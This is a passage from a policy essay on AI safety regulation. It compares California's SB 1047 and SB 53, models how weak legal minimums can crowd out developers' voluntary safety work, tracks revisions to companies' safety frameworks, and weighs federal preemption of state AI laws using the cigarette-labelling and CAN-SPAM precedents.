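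So a comprehensive ban was at best a long shot in 1963, and the partial treaty probably didn't displace one that year. Waiting would also have been risky. Kennedy died three months after the treaty was signed, and Khrushchev's colleagues ousted him in October 1964. Anyone resuming negotiations in 1965 would have faced two new leaders and a growing war in Vietnam.

The treaty's later effects are more open to criticism. The United States carried out roughly two-thirds of all its nuclear tests after 1963. These tests put far less radioactive material into the air than earlier ones, a large gain for public health, but the treaty did not stop either superpower from developing new weapons. Negotiators did not finish a comprehensive ban until 1996. The U.S. Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has never entered into force.

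Public pressure also declined. Many people had opposed testing because fallout was getting into milk and children's bones. Once the tests moved underground, they had much less reason to care. In the agenda-setter model, the treaty gave these people nearly everything they wanted, as a law at 3 would for the senator. The campaigners who wanted to end the arms race lost their most numerous allies. However, the same peace groups were also turning their attention to Vietnam, so the treaty was not the only cause of the decline.

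The treaty's preamble committed the three governments to seeking an end to all tests, which gave campaigners a promise to cite. But any amendment needed the consent of all three, so American opposition was enough to stop other members when they held a conference in 1991 to turn the treaty into a comprehensive ban.

On balance the treaty looks like a good bargain, though it probably reduced the pressure for a better one. A transparency law for AI might reduce pressure less, because it would not remove any danger that voters can see. A law that stopped chatbots from giving harmful advice to teenagers would be more like the treaty. It would solve a problem that many parents notice, and those parents might then have little interest in testing for rarer and larger disasters.

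### From SB 1047 to SB 53 in California

California offers a more recent test, with the same legislator and governor involved both times. In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 passed both houses of the legislature, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53. The table compares their main provisions:

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
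|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, and of some modified versions | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish one, with sensitive parts removed | Much the same, for the large developers |
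| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No equivalent ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None, though large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
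| Whistleblowers | Protected from retaliation | Protected, with an anonymous reporting channel at large developers |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 per cent for later violations, in cases of actual harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 and SB 53 have mostly the same documentation requirements, but they differ on what happens if a model turns out to be dangerous. SB 1047 would have made it illegal to release such a model and would have required annual audits. Under SB 53, a developer that publishes an honest account of a serious risk can generally release the model anyway, as long as it follows its own framework. For a model that took $500 million of computing to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $50 million under SB 1047. Under SB 53, the maximum is $1 million per violation.

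SB 53 is more than a shorter version, though, because it requires a public report with each new frontier model. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries could matter a great deal if the most dangerous systems spend months inside a company before release.

The weaker law came after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so it could only have displaced a second attempt at the stronger one. The legislature couldn't easily have passed SB 1047 over his veto. An override needs 54 of the 80 votes in the Assembly, and the bill had received fewer than 50. Newsom was due to remain governor until January 2027, so anyone who wanted a law before then had to write one he would sign.

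A version of SB 53 in summer 2025 would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. This suggests that Wiener was still trying to get more than transparency, and that the bill couldn't have passed with even a delayed audit requirement. It doesn't prove that Newsom would have vetoed the version with audits, and some supporters may have given up too early.

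We can't tell for certain from Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 what bill he would have accepted. He objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. But he later signed SB 53, which also covers only models above a very high computing threshold. He may therefore have objected more to SB 1047's duties and penalties than to which models it covered.

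In Cameron and McCarty's basic model, vetoes never happen, because the proposer knows what the veto player will accept and never sends a bill that will fail. A veto therefore suggests that the legislature did not know what the governor would accept, or that it had another reason to send the bill. Newsom had not said whether he would sign SB 1047 when the legislature voted on it. His veto revealed something about what he would accept, and he then asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended whistleblower protections, incident reporting and more transparency, and Wiener used it in writing SB 53. The failed stronger bill thus seems to have helped the weaker one pass.

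SB 53 was probably close to the most that could pass in 2025. Refusing it to wait for the next governor would have meant no state law on frontier models for about two more years, since SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and a bill signed in the autumn of 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Given how much AI systems changed in 2026 alone, that would have been a long time to go without a law in exchange for a better starting point.

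SB 53 could still make a stronger law harder to pass from 2027. A new governor with moderate views might have accepted audits in order to get any law at all, but can now refuse them by pointing to SB 53. If the new governor wants audits anyway, SB 53 does its supporters no harm, and its incident reports may give them better arguments. Wiener's allies could test whether SB 53 is an obstacle by reintroducing the audit requirement as a separate bill in the governor's first year. If the governor or leading legislators reject it because SB 53 already deals with the problem, that would be much better evidence of foreclosure than anything that happened in 2025.

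## How a weak legal minimum can lower developers' own safety effort

A weak law can also do damage without affecting any later law, by crowding out developers' own safety efforts. Developers already do some safety work that no law requires, perhaps because customers want it or their staff care about it. If a legal minimum leads them to do less of this work, AI could end up less safe than before the law passed.

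### A game with two companies

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a product that passes through two companies. A general developer builds an AI model, and a specialist adapts it, for example into a chatbot that answers hospital patients' questions. Each company can pay to make the product safer. They share the revenue, which rises with the product's final safety level. Before either company invests, a regulator can announce a minimum safety level for one or both of them.

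In the simplest version, safety is a single number. Suppose the companies split the revenue equally and all the cost and revenue constants are 1, so that revenue equals final safety. A company's costs are the square of the safety it adds, which means that each further improvement costs more than the last. If the general developer adds *g* and the specialist adds *s*, their payoffs are

general developer: ½(*g* + *s*) − *g*²

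specialist: ½(*g* + *s*) − *s*²

Without regulation, each company adds safety until a little more would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue. Both companies stop at 0.25, so final safety is 0.5. Each receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a payoff of 0.1875.

Now suppose the law requires the specialist to bring the product to a safety level of at least 0.45, which is below its current level. The general developer has no legal duty, and it knows that the specialist has to make up any shortfall. If the general developer adds nothing, the specialist has to add the full 0.45, at a cost of 0.2025. The specialist's half of the revenue is 0.225, so it still makes 0.0225 and stays in the market. The general developer gets 0.225 without doing any safety work, which is more than the 0.1875 it got before, so it adds nothing and final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.45.

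If the general developer adds nothing, it gets half of the minimum, so it gains by doing so only if the minimum is above 0.375. Below that, both companies act as they did before the law. If the minimum is above 0.5, the specialist would lose money by doing all the work, so the general developer adds just enough to keep it in the market. Final safety then equals the minimum and is higher than it was without the law. A rule for the specialist alone therefore lowers safety only if the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.5.

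| Legal minimum | General developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | General developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.3 for the specialist | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.45 for the specialist | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.0225 |
| 0.6 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the general developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

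Laufer and colleagues prove that however the companies divide the revenue, as long as both get a share, some minimum for the specialist will lower safety. But the range of harmful minimums can be narrow. It runs from 0.45 to 0.5 if the general developer gets 20 per cent of the revenue. The damage can also be small if the companies agree on their shares after the regulator announces the rule. In one of the paper's examples, the specialist's minimum is 0.49 and the companies choose the split that gives them the most in total. The general developer takes about 88 per cent of the revenue and still adds 0.245 to safety, so safety falls only from 0.5 to 0.49.

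A weak minimum for the general developer alone does no harm in this game. The specialist adds 0.25 regardless of what the general developer does, so a minimum of 0.1 for the general developer changes nothing, and a minimum of 0.3 raises final safety to 0.55. This is reassuring for the advocate, whose transparency bill would apply to frontier developers. The danger is greater with a law that regulates medical chatbots but exempts the developers of the underlying models.

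### How two minimums can help both companies

In the last row of the table, the law requires a level of 0.5 from the general developer and 1 from the specialist. Final safety doubles, and both companies earn more than they did without regulation, although they didn't choose these levels themselves.

They couldn't have trusted each other to do so. Suppose they agree to add 0.5 each, and the general developer goes first. The specialist would then do better to break the agreement and add only 0.25, which would give it 0.3125 instead of 0.25. The general developer would be left with 0.125, less than it gets with no agreement. It expects this, so it adds only 0.25 itself. Legal minimums solve the problem because neither company can break the agreement.

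Laufer and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why some companies call for regulation. Here a company wants the law to bind its business partner, rather than to impose costs on its competitors.

A modest second minimum, for the general developer, can also fix a harmful rule. If the specialist's minimum is 0.45, requiring 0.2 from the general developer is enough. The general developer would earn 0.185 by adding only 0.2, slightly less than the 0.1875 it gets from adding 0.25. It therefore goes back to adding 0.25, and final safety returns to 0.5.

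Laufer and colleagues also studied a version in which the companies invest in both performance and safety. They solved 49,686 cases with different minimums and revenue shares, and again found that weak rules for the specialist could lower safety, while rules for both companies could help everyone. These results are calculated from the model's assumptions, not observed in real companies, and some of the assumptions are doubtful for AI.

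The regulator in the model can measure safety exactly, and no company can sell a product below the legal minimum. Real regulators rely on imperfect tests. If the specialist could pass a test without making its chatbot much safer, the general developer could stop its own safety work and leave a larger gap than the model predicts. If the specialist could ignore the rule, the general developer couldn't count on the specialist to make up the shortfall, and would have less reason to cut back.

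Revenue in the model also rises with safety, which is the only reason the companies do any safety work before the law exists. This assumption is plausible for a hospital buying a chatbot, because the hospital suffers if the chatbot gives bad advice. It is much less plausible for the risk that a stranger uses an AI system to make a biological weapon, since few customers would pay extra to prevent that. If customers pay nothing for safety, the companies in the model do no safety work without a law, so a weak minimum has no voluntary effort to displace.

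The model also treats safety work by the two companies as interchangeable. In practice, a specialist may be unable to remove dangerous knowledge from an AI model that someone else trained. A general developer that did no safety work could then end up with an AI model that no specialist can legally sell.

### Whether a rule can replace a sense of duty

Some developers work on risks that their customers don't pay them to reduce, presumably because people at those companies feel responsible for what they build. A law could weaken that motive too. The best-known evidence that formal rules can do this comes from day-care centres in Israel.

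Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa where parents sometimes collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay after closing time. After four weeks of observation, six of the ten centres introduced a fine for lateness. According to a summary by Zviran, an Israeli firm, the fine was 10 shekels for being more than ten minutes late, and late arrivals rose from an average of eight a week at each centre to about twice that number. When the centres dropped the fine, lateness did not fall back.

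One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned the teacher's time into something they could buy. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, call this explanation intuitively powerful. Gneezy and Rustichini also argue that a penalty can change what people know. A parent who had vaguely feared the centre might refuse to keep her child would learn that the consequence was only 10 shekels. If so, she could have come late more often without feeling any less guilty.

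Six centres are a small sample. The original data were also weekly averages for each centre (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005, *The Second Day-Care Center Study*), so they can't show whether many parents became slightly less punctual or a few became much less punctual.

The result may also depend on how the centres charged the fine. Living Economics, an educational website, points out that the fine was the same however late a parent was, that it appeared on the monthly bill, and that other parents didn't know who had paid. A fine that rose with each offence, or that everyone heard about, might have worked as a punishment.

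Like the fine in Haifa, SB 53's penalties are small enough that managers could easily treat them as a price. For a developer large enough to have the law's heaviest duties, the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Unlike the fines in Haifa, however, a state penalty against a leading AI company would probably get press coverage.

The effect might be larger inside a company. Suppose a researcher wants to delay a release for another month of testing. Before the law passed, her colleagues had to judge whether the model was safe enough. Now a lawyer can tell them that the company has met its legal duties, and some may take that to mean the model is safe enough. The law could also strengthen her case, since she can now warn that skipping a promised test would be illegal. The day-care study can't show which is more common in AI companies.

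SB 53 also gives developers a more direct reason to promise less. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a developer can be fined for violating its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises to test every model for a month before release could break that promise by releasing one a day early, while a company that promises to test models "as appropriate" can hardly break its promise. A law that enforces voluntary promises without setting their content may therefore encourage vague ones.

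### Safety frameworks before and after disclosure law

If disclosure laws have this effect, it should be visible in developers' frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced individual commitments through 12 revisions of seven developers' frameworks, recording whether each commitment became stronger or weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Half of the revisions came after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

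| | Six revisions before 2026 | Six revisions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing commitments weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 113 | 117 |
| Existing commitments strengthened | 31 | 45 |
| New commitments | 52 | 121 |

Companies weakened, removed or moved 78 per cent of the existing commitments they changed in substance before 2026, and 72 per cent afterwards. They also added more than twice as many new commitments in 2026 than before. In a simple count of changes, weakenings outnumbered improvements by 113 to 83 in the earlier revisions, but improvements outnumbered weakenings by 166 to 117 in the later ones.

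That reversal depends on Meta, whose 2026 revision added 57 commitments. Without that revision, the later revisions contain 106 weakenings and 96 improvements. A count also treats every commitment as equally important, but a company could add a dozen commitments about paperwork and still become less cautious by weakening one important rule. In the same 2026 revision, Meta changed its rule for models that reach its "high" risk threshold from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations".

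Some frameworks became less precise in 2026. xAI had promised not to deploy a model that was dishonest at least half the time on the MASK honesty benchmark. In June it replaced that promise with a general statement about acceptable risk. But Google DeepMind's April revision strengthened ten existing commitments and weakened six.

Microsoft provides the clearest sign of a company moving down to a legal minimum. It used to promise to discuss how to improve its framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve. Microsoft wrote in its list of changes that it did this "to align with regulatory obligations". Twelve months is the longest interval that the European Union's code of practice allows between assessments. The change is small, and Microsoft can still review its framework more often, but it is very close to what critics of weak minimums predict.

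Anthropic first issued a separate compliance framework 13 days before SB 53 took effect. It removed some commitments about security audits from its responsible scaling policy, and Zhu found a less detailed version of them in the compliance framework. Anthropic may be starting to separate what the law requires from what it chooses to do, or it may just be organizing its documents better. In the compliance framework, it also promises to list the changes in each material update, which goes slightly beyond SB 53's requirement to publish a justification.

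These comparisons can't show whether disclosure law caused any of the overall changes. Zhu makes no causal claim and has no comparison group of similar developers that the laws didn't cover. Companies could have rewritten their frameworks because of competition, new kinds of risk or experience with earlier versions. Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause, for example, had more to do with competitors than with disclosure.

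Companies could also have prepared for the law early. xAI published a revision on 30 December 2025 that mostly strengthened or added commitments. Zhu counts it as before the law, although only by two days. Counting it as after the law would make the weakening shares 80 per cent before and 71 per cent after, a slightly larger improvement.

Developers commonly weakened their safety frameworks even before SB 53 took effect. Stelling and colleagues found that in August 2025 xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. The next month, Google DeepMind replaced a threshold that mentioned a doubling in the speed of AI progress with one that mentioned only "substantially accelerating" progress. Phrases like "may consider" were already widespread in the frameworks they studied. They caution that a company can simplify a public document while improving what it does internally, or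 the reverse.

The counts are somewhat uncertain. Language models did the first round of coding and all the independent checks, and Zhu was the only human coder. When a commitment became stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened. Leaving out these mixed cases lowers the overall weakening share from 75 to 70 per cent, so weakening would still be much more common than strengthening.

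SB 53's duty to justify changes doesn't seem to have made them much easier to follow. When companies explained a revision, their explanations failed to clearly identify 60 per cent of the substantive changes before 2026 and 67 per cent afterwards. There were only eight such revisions, so the difference may mean little. Zhu proposes making developers list every substantive change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. The advocate could add this requirement to her bill with little burden on developers, and it would help her find out whether they lower their own standards after the bill passes. To stop them from doing so, the bill would also have to specify some of what a framework must contain, because a company can meet a duty to disclose its promises by promising very little.

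## Federal laws that block stronger state rules

A federal transparency act would also change what states may do, and that could matter more than the duties it places on developers. The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so the wording of one sentence in the act could determine whether it ends every stricter state rule on the subject or leaves them all in force.

### How a federal law overrides a state one

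A federal statute can spell out which state laws it overrides, which is called express preemption. In implied preemption, a court infers the override from the rest of the statute. The court may find that federal rules cover a subject so thoroughly that they leave no room for state rules, or that the two laws conflict, either because nobody could obey both or because the state law would obstruct the federal law's purpose.

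Suppose Congress passes a law that says, "A frontier developer must test each new model for its ability to help make weapons, and must publish the results before release." The drafter can make this law a ceiling by adding, "No state may impose a duty concerning these tests that differs from this section or adds to it." To make it a floor, the drafter can instead add, "A state may require more than this section does, but may not excuse anyone from it." The table shows what happens in three states.

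| State law | With the ceiling | With the floor |
|---|---|---|
| None | Developer tests its own models | Developer tests its own models |
| Outside experts must run the tests | Developer tests its own models | Outside experts run the tests |
| Developer may publish a month after release | Developer publishes before release | Developer publishes before release |

The two versions differ only in the state that wants more. Both of them raise the standard in the other two.

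Many statutes also contain a savings clause, which lists state laws that survive, such as the ordinary law of negligence, but courts sometimes block claims under those laws anyway. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a woman injured in a car without an airbag sued the manufacturer for negligence. The Supreme Court ruled against her 5–4, even though the federal car safety act had a savings clause for such suits. Federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose between airbags and other restraints, and a duty to install airbags would have removed that choice. An AI developer could likewise argue that Congress meant to let it choose its own testers, so a court could treat a carelessly written federal minimum as a maximum. Drafters can reduce this risk by stating in the act that stricter state rules don't obstruct its purpose.

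### The cigarette warning

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. That June the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, adopted a rule requiring every cigarette packet and advertisement to say that smoking is dangerous and may cause death from cancer and other diseases. New York passed its own labelling law in 1965.

Congress acted before the FTC's rule took effect. Its 1965 act required cigarette packets to say "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health" and barred any other health warning on them. It also barred officials from requiring any warning in advertisements until July 1969. These limits applied to the FTC as well as the states, so the commission withdrew its rule.

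As the 1969 date approached, the FTC again proposed warnings in advertisements. The Federal Communications Commission proposed to ban cigarette advertising from radio and television, and the California Senate voted to ban it everywhere. Congress responded with an amendment that went further than the 1965 act. It changed the packet warning to say that the Surgeon General had determined that smoking is dangerous, banned broadcast advertising from January 1971, and let the FTC act on other advertising from July 1971. Printed advertisements carried warnings from 1972.

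The amendment, however, also replaced a temporary limit on state regulation of cigarette advertising with a wider and permanent one. States could no longer impose any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on cigarette advertising. From 1967, stations that ran cigarette advertisements also had to give free airtime to anti-smoking messages, and cigarette consumption per adult fell in each of the next three years. When the broadcast ban ended the advertisements, most of the free messages ended too, and consumption rose for three years.

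Courts later gave these laws effects that few people had discussed in the 1960s. Rose Cipollone, who had smoked since 1942, sued three cigarette companies in 1983 after developing lung cancer, and her family continued the case after she died the following year. In 1992 the Supreme Court decided that the 1965 act did not block such suits. But the controlling opinion on the 1969 amendment treated an award of damages as a "requirement". Smokers could therefore no longer win by arguing that advertisements after 1969 should have carried clearer warnings, although they could still sue over fraud and broken promises.

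In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed the power to regulate cigarettes as devices that deliver a drug. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2000, again by five votes to four. One of its main reasons was that Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965, which together formed a separate system of regulation. These modest laws thus helped to keep the FDA out, although none of them contained a clause excluding it.

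Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009, 44 years after the first labelling act. It also let states restrict when, where and how companies advertise cigarettes, but not the content of the advertisements. Congress ordered large picture warnings too, but lawsuits and delays kept them off packets for more than 15 years.

The FTC had already adopted its stronger warning when the 1965 act displaced it. Even without the act, the warning might not have survived, because the tobacco companies disputed the FTC's power to issue it. Its effect on smoking is even harder to estimate. The nearest evidence is a 2016 trial in which Brewer and colleagues put either picture warnings or the existing text warnings on the packets of 2,149 smokers for four weeks. In the picture group, 40 per cent tried to quit, compared with 34 per cent in the text group. The FTC's blunter sentence would probably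 have had less effect than a picture, but about 42 per cent of American adults smoked in 1965, so even a small effect would have helped many people.

### California's spam law

In September 2003 California passed a law that banned commercial email to Californians who had neither agreed to receive it nor done business with the sender. Recipients could sue for $1,000 per message. The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2004.

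President Bush signed the federal CAN-SPAM Act on 16 December, and it took effect on the same New Year's Day. The act lets companies email anyone until that person asks them to stop, as long as they don't disguise who they are or mislead people in the subject line. Government agencies and internet providers can sue, but ordinary recipients can't. The act overrides state laws that expressly regulate commercial email, except for rules against falsity and deception, so California's consent rule never bound anyone. Twenty years later, federal law still let companies email strangers until they objected.

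This is unusually clear evidence of foreclosure, because the stronger rule had passed and was two weeks from taking effect when the weaker federal act cancelled it. It is less certain how much California lost. Much of the spam came from people who hid their identity and broke the federal act, and they would presumably have ignored a state law too. The European Union told its members to require consent by the end of October 2003, but Europeans kept receiving spam, much of it from abroad.

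A consent rule should work better on companies that officials can find. Canada introduced one in 2014, and Cloudmark, a security company that sells email filters, later reported a 37 per cent fall in spam sent from Canada. Cloudmark simply compared spam before and after the rule, so other changes may explain some of the fall. California's law would probably have reduced marketing from established businesses but done little about fraud.

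It might also have changed which emails people in other states received. A sender often can't tell whether an email address belongs to a Californian, so a cautious national company would have had to ask everyone for consent. People who wanted less spam could welcome this, but businesses objected that one state was setting the rule for the whole country. The technology industry objects to state AI laws for much the same reason.

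### Attempts to stop state AI laws without replacing them

The first big attempt to preempt state AI laws came in 2025, when Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them to a budget bill. The proposal included no federal safety duties to replace the state laws. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt, in the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

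President Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. His Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money from states with AI laws that the administration considered "onerous". In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

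An executive order can start lawsuits and set conditions on some funding, but it can't repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has made this point in response to each of the administration's moves. In July the FTC asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as impliedly preempted where they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

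Pressure can still lead a state to weaken its rules where the legal argument against them is weak. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a milder law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's view that the new law drops many important testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but businesses had also been complaining about the original act since 2024.

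In Utah, the White House intervened before a bill could pass. HB 286, by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required the largest frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Companies whose chatbots were popular enough, and open enough to minors, would also have had to publish child protection plans. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". A House committee had supported the bill unanimously, but it died in the Senate. The administration published its own framework for Congress five weeks after the letter.

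The letter had no legal force, and Utah's senators may have had their own doubts about the bill. But a Republican legislature dropped a Republican's bill after the letter was sent, which is fairly good evidence that the letter mattered. The episode doesn't seem to have hurt Fiefia with voters. In June he unseated a state senator with 69.5 per cent of the primary vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and he plans to bring the bill back in 2027.

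### The Great American AI Act

The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 was the first serious proposal to preempt state laws in exchange for federal duties on AI developers. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and let licensed outside auditors examine them every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that both these duties and the freeze on state laws about AI development would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

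In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft's duties the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. But he concluded that, because of the freeze, the draft as written would do more harm than good.

Bullock thinks federal rules could do things that state laws can't. Illinois requires outside audits, but the developer pays the auditor and the law gives no official explicit power to write detailed rules, so auditors may compete by being lenient. California has no realistic way to make xAI replace its thin safety framework with one as detailed as its competitors'. The federal draft would have let officials license auditors, set rules on conflicts of interest and fix a minimum quality for safety frameworks. Bullock also argues that the federal government will have to handle any severe AI emergency, and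 that it needs years to build the staff and expertise.

He objects to the phrase that defined the freeze, which covered state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. The CAN-SPAM Act overrides state laws that "expressly" regulate email, so a court can mostly decide by reading the state law. Under "specifically", a court might instead look at what the law does in practice. The Supreme Court did this in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). California had banned the sale of meat from certain mistreated pigs, while a federal act barred states from regulating slaughterhouses. The Court struck down the ban because it worked as a command to slaughterhouses.

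On that reading, the freeze could have reached well beyond laws on catastrophic risk. Suppose a state requires chatbot operators to prevent their chatbots from encouraging self-harm, and the only reliable way to comply is to retrain the model. A court could treat the state law as regulating development and strike it down, even though the federal draft had no rule on the subject. Bullock thought the freeze would almost certainly override parts of Texas's AI law, including its ban on developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material.

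Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and an independent wrote to Congress to demand that it remove the freeze. Fiefia was one of them.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add and take away

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill on 23 July. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) covers companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on bigger companies. The table is based on the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. The money thresholds cover the previous three years, and each group also has the duties of the groups listed above it.

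| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Publish a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents |
| Large: revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, pass it through a yearly independent audit, and report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Very large: revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Let a licensed outside organisation continually assess whether the safeguards are adequate |

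These duties go well beyond those in SB 53. The penalty is up to $1 million for each day a violation continues, so a month's delay could cost $30 million instead of $1 million. Section 8 would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that ARI complained SB 53 does not give officials.

Section 9(b), the ceiling, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. States would keep their general laws, their rules on how people use AI and their protections for minors. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and at similar laws. Bullock had described a similar approach, in which federal rules replace only the state rules on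 the same subjects, as a very reasonable compromise. Nat Purser, who had doubts about the June draft, also praised the narrower preemption in a statement on Capitol Releases.

But the ceiling covers most of what the advocate wants states to be able to do. A state requirement that outside experts test each model before release would probably count as an audit. A state ban on releasing dangerous models might survive, since it doesn't fit neatly into any of the three areas, but it would be hard to enforce without audits or reports. The summary also gives no expiry date for the ceiling, whereas the June freeze would have lapsed after three years.

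Some of the bill's other provisions would also limit stronger rules. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets officials raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. For example, a company might have revenue of $600 million a year, spend $900 million on AI development over three years and train a very powerful model cheaply. SB 53 would place its heaviest duties on that company. The federal bill would require neither a framework nor an audit, and no state could impose those requirements instead.

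The bill would also protect the outside assessors from lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe, except in cases of death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Victims would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and people who lost only property could not sue the assessor. Assessors would therefore have less to fear from approving a dangerous model, and the main remaining threat would be losing their licence.

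The bill would also limit the federal government. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Under the bill, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through Section 8, which would give developers hearings, time limits and a right to appeal. If Section 8 proved too narrow in an emergency, officials would have no other power to use.

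### The case for one national standard

A company trains an AI model once and sells it everywhere. It can't easily train separate versions for California and Texas, so one state's rules on how companies train or test models affect the whole country, including people who can't vote in that state. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, writes in a draft statute that a patchwork of such rules fragments safety practices and especially burdens start-ups and open-source developers. His draft would leave states in charge of how people use AI.

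Matt Schruers runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. At a December debate covered in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, he gave an example from online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. Large companies can hire lawyers to deal with such problems, but a small one may leave the state.

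People who care mainly about safety also have reasons to want one standard. Experienced safety staff are scarce, and writing several versions of the same report takes time they could spend on research. A single office that receives every incident report can notice patterns that states would miss if each had only part of the evidence. A federal agency can also use classified information about foreign attacks.

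Offering preemption can also win votes for stronger federal duties. Obernolte supported the 2025 moratorium, which would have given the public almost nothing in return. A year later he was sponsoring independent audits and emergency powers to suspend a model. He would probably not have agreed to either without preemption, and few other Republicans were offering as much. If the choice is between strong federal duties with preemption and no federal duties at all, preemption may be worth accepting.

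The industry's argument about what up to 50 legislatures might do next is more persuasive than its figures. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, while Section 9(b) would affect only a few of them. Bullock describes the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical, so the current patchwork of frontier laws is small.

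### When a federal law is worse than none

Critics of a ceiling want states to be able to pass those future laws. Bullock argues that states have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has, so a ceiling could leave the country with its 2026 rules indefinitely while AI becomes more dangerous. Fiefia said at the December debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but he objects to freezing state lawmaking while the technology changes.

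On this view, a federal law can improve protection on the day it passes and still reduce it over time. An invented example shows when this happens. Suppose today's state laws are worth 2 points of protection a year. Each year there is a 25 per cent chance that a large state passes a much stronger law, which in practice binds every frontier developer and is worth 6 points a year from the following year. A federal law worth 4 points a year would double today's protection. The table adds up the average protection over time, assuming Congress doesn't change its law.

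| | Total after 3 years | Total after 7 years |
|---|---|---|
| No federal law | 8.8 | 28.1 |
| Federal law worth 4, with a ceiling | 12 | 28 |
| Federal law worth 2.5, with a ceiling | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Federal law worth 4, with a floor | 13.4 | 35.1 |

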